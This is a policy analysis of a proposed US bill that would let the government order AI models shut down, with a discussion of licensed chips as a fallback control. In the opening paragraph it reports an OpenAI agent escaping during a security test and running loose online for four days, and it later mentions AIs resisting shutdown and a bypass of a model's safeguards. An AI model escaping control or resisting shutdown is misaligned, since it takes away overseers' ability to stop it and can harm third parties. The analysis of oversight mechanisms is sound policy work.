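In July 2026 two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed giving the US government explicit power to order a shutdown. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the proposal came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. Lieu writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the agent's targets included Hugging Face and that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days.

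The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), dated 23 July 2026, was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the bill as imposing a duty on developers of the most powerful systems. The bill's text also covers companies that operate such a system and offer it to others, even if they didn't develop it. But a company is covered only if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, and only if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop.

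| Company or person | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|
| Developer selling access to its own large model | Yes, if it earns enough from it |
| Large cloud serving somebody else's open-weight model | Yes, if it earns enough from it |
| Small provider serving the same model | No, because its revenue is too low |
| Firm that only rents out GPUs | Probably not, because its customer operates the model |
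| University or hobbyist | No, if the use is personal, academic or non-commercial |

As drafted, the bill would therefore miss nearly all small providers. This is the case in the invented example above where only the large clouds receive the order and at least 30% of the use continues.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could change this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and technology, which it would have to do within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that. It would have to consider how developers make their weights available, which might lead it to include hosts of open models, but also the burden on small businesses, which might lead it to leave them out.

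The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. After a serious incident, the department could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would also have to keep the weights, so the halt could be reversed.

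The company would have to tell the model's users and other operators about the order as far as practicable, but the judge in the 3FN case told suppliers not to warn the host. Lawful users of an AI model need to know why their service has stopped, and an order addressed to hundreds of providers would be hard to keep secret. Advance warning seems to have made little difference to Stark and Aeza, but it might help a defiant AI host more if that host stood to lose its servers.

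The bill covers incidents in which an AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, or resists being shut down. It might not cover a person deliberately using an open-weight model to commit crimes. The June order might not have qualified either, since it responded to a way around Fable 5's safeguards rather than to harm the model had done. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn more generally in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

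### Chips that need a licence

Some planners would prefer a control that works even if a host refuses to obey. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A research paper from the same year called chips the best point of control because so few companies make them, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. Under its proposals, a regulator might have to renew each chip's licence periodically, and a chip could disable itself if somebody tampered with it. The paper acknowledged that some of its ideas had drawbacks or might not be feasible.

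The closest parallel to chip licensing in the takedown record is the control of domain names, which cut criminals off from Avalanche's infected machines. Copies of an open-weight model don't share domain names, but they all need chips. A chip licence could therefore reach small providers that officials had not found, including those in countries that ignored the order.

Requiring licences for new GPUs would take years to have much effect, because the GPUs already in use don't need one, and hosts could keep running models on them until they wore out or became too slow to be worth the electricity. When a licence expires, the chip stops everything its owner is running on it, so this design suits an order against all large models much better than an order against one.
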